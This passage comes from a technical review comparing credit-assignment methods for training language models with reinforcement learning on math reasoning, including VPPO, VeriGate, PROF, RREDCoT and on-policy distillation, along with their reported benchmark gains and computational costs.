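Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a tree of reasoning steps where correct paths are rare, outcome rewards need exponentially many samples, while their rewards need a number roughly proportional to the depth. Like the similar gap in the previous section's guessing game, this one depends on reliable feedback about each step.

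VPPO has a drawback that a perfect PRM would not remove. Suppose two opening steps are both correct, but one leads to success 80% of the time and the other 20%. With outcome credit, their average scores differ by 0.6. Under VPPO, either step still receives 0.5 when the attempt fails, so the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, a difference of 0.3. The policy gets a stronger signal about which steps are wrong but a weaker one about which correct approach to choose.

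VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, uses a PRM only when every response in the group has failed. Otherwise, it is identical to GRPO. In an all-wrong group, each step gets the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps, normalised across the group.

The paper's reported gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the average over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. Without the gate, the smaller model's average fell below GRPO's, so the improvement depended on leaving the outcome in control.

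VeriGate has to rely on the PRM where it is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH but poorly on DAPO-MATH, where many correct responses got low scores. When they trained only on problems that GRPO had left unsolved, success stayed close to zero with VeriGate too.

The summed scores also bring back the incentive to pad responses. Normalising does not remove this incentive, because it cancels only changes that affect all steps in the group equally. The gate limits the harm, because the outcome reward replaces the summed scores as soon as one response in the group succeeds.

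### Filtering with a PRM

PROF, a method from Ye and colleagues, uses PRM scores to select training responses but not to compute rewards. The policy generates more responses than it will train on, and a program checks the answers. PROF keeps the correct responses with the highest average step scores, excluding any with a single step or too many steps. It selects incorrect responses either at random or by lowest score. The goal is to keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, which are then used for ordinary GRPO training.

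Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| Outcome reward plus average PRM score | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF, wrong responses kept at random | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF, wrong responses kept by score | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

The PRM came from the Qwen team, and using its scores as rewards hurt the Llama model most, because that model's responses were less like the PRM's training data. Filtering only the correct responses still helped the Llama model. With a much weaker PRM, PROF scored 50.5% to 51.0% on the 7-billion-parameter model, so it tolerates a fair amount of scoring error.

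PROF is a coarse filter, however. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the responses with correct answers removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with about 50% if half were discarded at random. By this measure, the flawed share of responses with correct answers falls from 26% to 18%. Every token in a remaining response still gets the same score, so PROF improves the selection of responses but not the assignment of credit within them.

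Ye and colleagues also ran one of the few comparisons with equal computation, counting generation, PRM scoring and training. They compared GRPO on all 16 responses with PROF on the best 8 of 16, and PROF gained almost two points more. A second experiment used RAFT++, an algorithm that trains only on correct responses. Accuracy was 35.3% with four responses per problem, 37.8% with eight, and 39.3% when PROF chose four of eight. More than half of PROF's apparent gain over the four-response run could therefore be obtained by training on more responses.

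### Dividing the outcome among segments

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, divide the outcome's credit among parts of the response. They cut the response at line breaks and similar markers, then merge neighbouring segments in which the policy had little uncertainty until they have the number they want. After each segment, the model computes how likely it would be to write the reference answer at that point, R̂, and the reference solution, v̂. A segment's share of the credit is proportional to the change:

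(R̂ after − R̂ before) + (v̂ after − v̂ before)

This doesn't require generating new text, because the model only processes the reference and adds up its token probabilities. Monte Carlo estimates for 30 AIME problems, with at most 40 segments per response, took 100 GPU-hours. Training with RREDCoT took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as training without it.

With responses of up to 25,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME when trained with RREDCoT and 85.0% when trained with GRPO. RREDCoT scored lower than GRPO on the 2025 AIME (58.3% against 60.0%) and higher on the 2026 AIME (47.5% against 44.2%). It scored about two points higher on each of the two other benchmarks. An AIME has 30 problems, so even the largest AIME difference amounts to fewer than two problems. The GRPO run used a checker for its rewards, while RREDCoT appears to have used the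 probability of the reference answer, which makes it harder to attribute the differences to credit assignment.

RREDCoT's estimates agreed with Monte Carlo values better later in a response than earlier. They are also biased when a problem has several good solutions. If the reference uses algebra and the policy finds a valid geometric argument, each good geometric step may make the algebraic solution less likely and so lose credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues expect this to be rare in mathematics, but acknowledge that the estimates could then be meaningless. As with a critic at λ=0, an error in a segment's share directly causes an error in its credit.

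Without a reference solution, a simpler option is to give more credit to tokens where the policy was uncertain. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that a token's average information about the outcome cannot exceed its entropy, a measure of how undecided the policy was. A token the policy was nearly certain of can therefore have only a small effect on average. When they trained only on tokens from correct responses, training on the low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many additional steps to reach the same AIME accuracy as training on the high-entropy ones. But entropy only sets an upper limit on the credit. The policy can be completely undecided between "so" and "thus" even when the choice has no effect on the answer.

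### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the policy writes a response and a second model, the teacher, reads it. The teacher can be a stronger model, or the same model with extra information such as a reference solution. Each token gets the reward

log π_teacher(token | prefix) − log π(token | prefix)

which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the policy did. Summed over a response and averaged over many, this reward is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy matches the teacher. Ordinary distillation trains the policy on text that the teacher wrote. Here the policy learns from its own responses, including the situations its own mistakes create.

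The signal is dense because the teacher computes a probability for every token anyway, and it takes little compute because the teacher generates no tokens. For a response of 20,000 tokens in 100 steps, sampling eight continuations per step at an average of 10,000 tokens each would generate 8 million tokens. The teacher only processes the original 20,000, which it can do in parallel. This helps explain why a developer might use distillation even after choosing a single outcome score for reinforcement learning, as with GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

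Whether these rewards are good credit depends on the teacher. An ideal one would write as the policy itself does in the responses that turn out to be correct. He and colleagues use this distribution as their target for credit. By Bayes' rule, the reward for a token would then be

log(V after / V before)

where V is the policy's chance of success. In the five-step example, the false claim would get log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, its correction +1.39, and restating the problem zero. Such a teacher would assign credit much as a perfect critic does, but no one has access to it.

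Real teachers also differ from the policy in ways that don't affect success. If the policy makes a false claim with probability 0.2 and the teacher would make it with probability 0.02, the claim gets a credit of −2.3. If the policy opens a sentence with "so" with probability 0.5 and the teacher would with probability 0.05, that word also gets −2.3. In a long response, the credit from thousands of small differences in style can outweigh the credit on the few tokens that decided the result.

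In long responses, an early mistake causes a further problem because the teacher scores every later token in a context that contains the mistake. If the teacher would continue from the mistake, it rewards careful work towards a wrong answer. If it would stop and correct the mistake, it penalises the later tokens that continue, even though the error was made earlier. Many implementations credit each token only with its own term, so these penalties don't change the credit given to the token that caused them.

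A teacher that has seen the solution may also favour jumping to a key step that the policy could not have found, and the policy may learn to assert such steps without being able to derive them. InT discards corrections that contain the answer, which guards against the most obvious version of this problem.

*InT* illustrates why it matters that the policy writes the text it is trained on. A model fine-tuned on complete reference solutions before GRPO averaged 21.2% on the four test benchmarks, below the untrained model's 25.1%. Those solutions were very unlikely under the policy. On-policy distillation avoids such text, but without a separate outcome reward it cannot favour a correct response to which the teacher assigns low probability.

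### What each method assumes

| Method | What it needs | Main source of error | Change from GRPO, in points | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InT | Reference solution, restarts from a prefix | Wrong location of the error, lucky corrections | +3.0 | Corrections and their continuations |
| VPPO | PRM that finds the first error | Correct steps into dead ends | +1.4 to +1.9 | About 10% per update |
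| VeriGate | PRM that works on unsolved problems | PRM errors, padding | +1.6 to +3.0 | PRM scoring |
| PROF | PRM that can rank responses | Flawed responses that pass the filter | −0.9 to +3.0 | Extra responses, PRM scoring |
| RREDCoT | Reference answer and solution | Valid solutions unlike the reference | +2.3 | 50% to 100% |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher whose probabilities are available | Differences in style, early mistakes | Depends on the teacher | One teacher pass per response |

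The gains were measured on different models and benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Most of the comparisons also give each method the same number of updates, which favours methods that use more computation per update. RREDCoT's gain of 2.3 points, for example, took 1.5 to 2 times the computation. GRPO with twice as many responses per problem might have closed some of that gap, as training on more responses did in the RAFT++ experiment.

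For agent tasks, the ability to restart is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Reference solutions are also less useful, since two agents can fix the same bug through entirely different sequences of actions. PROF and on-policy distillation are easier to apply because they need only the recorded transcript, but the PRM or teacher still has to score actions whose effects the transcript may not fully show.
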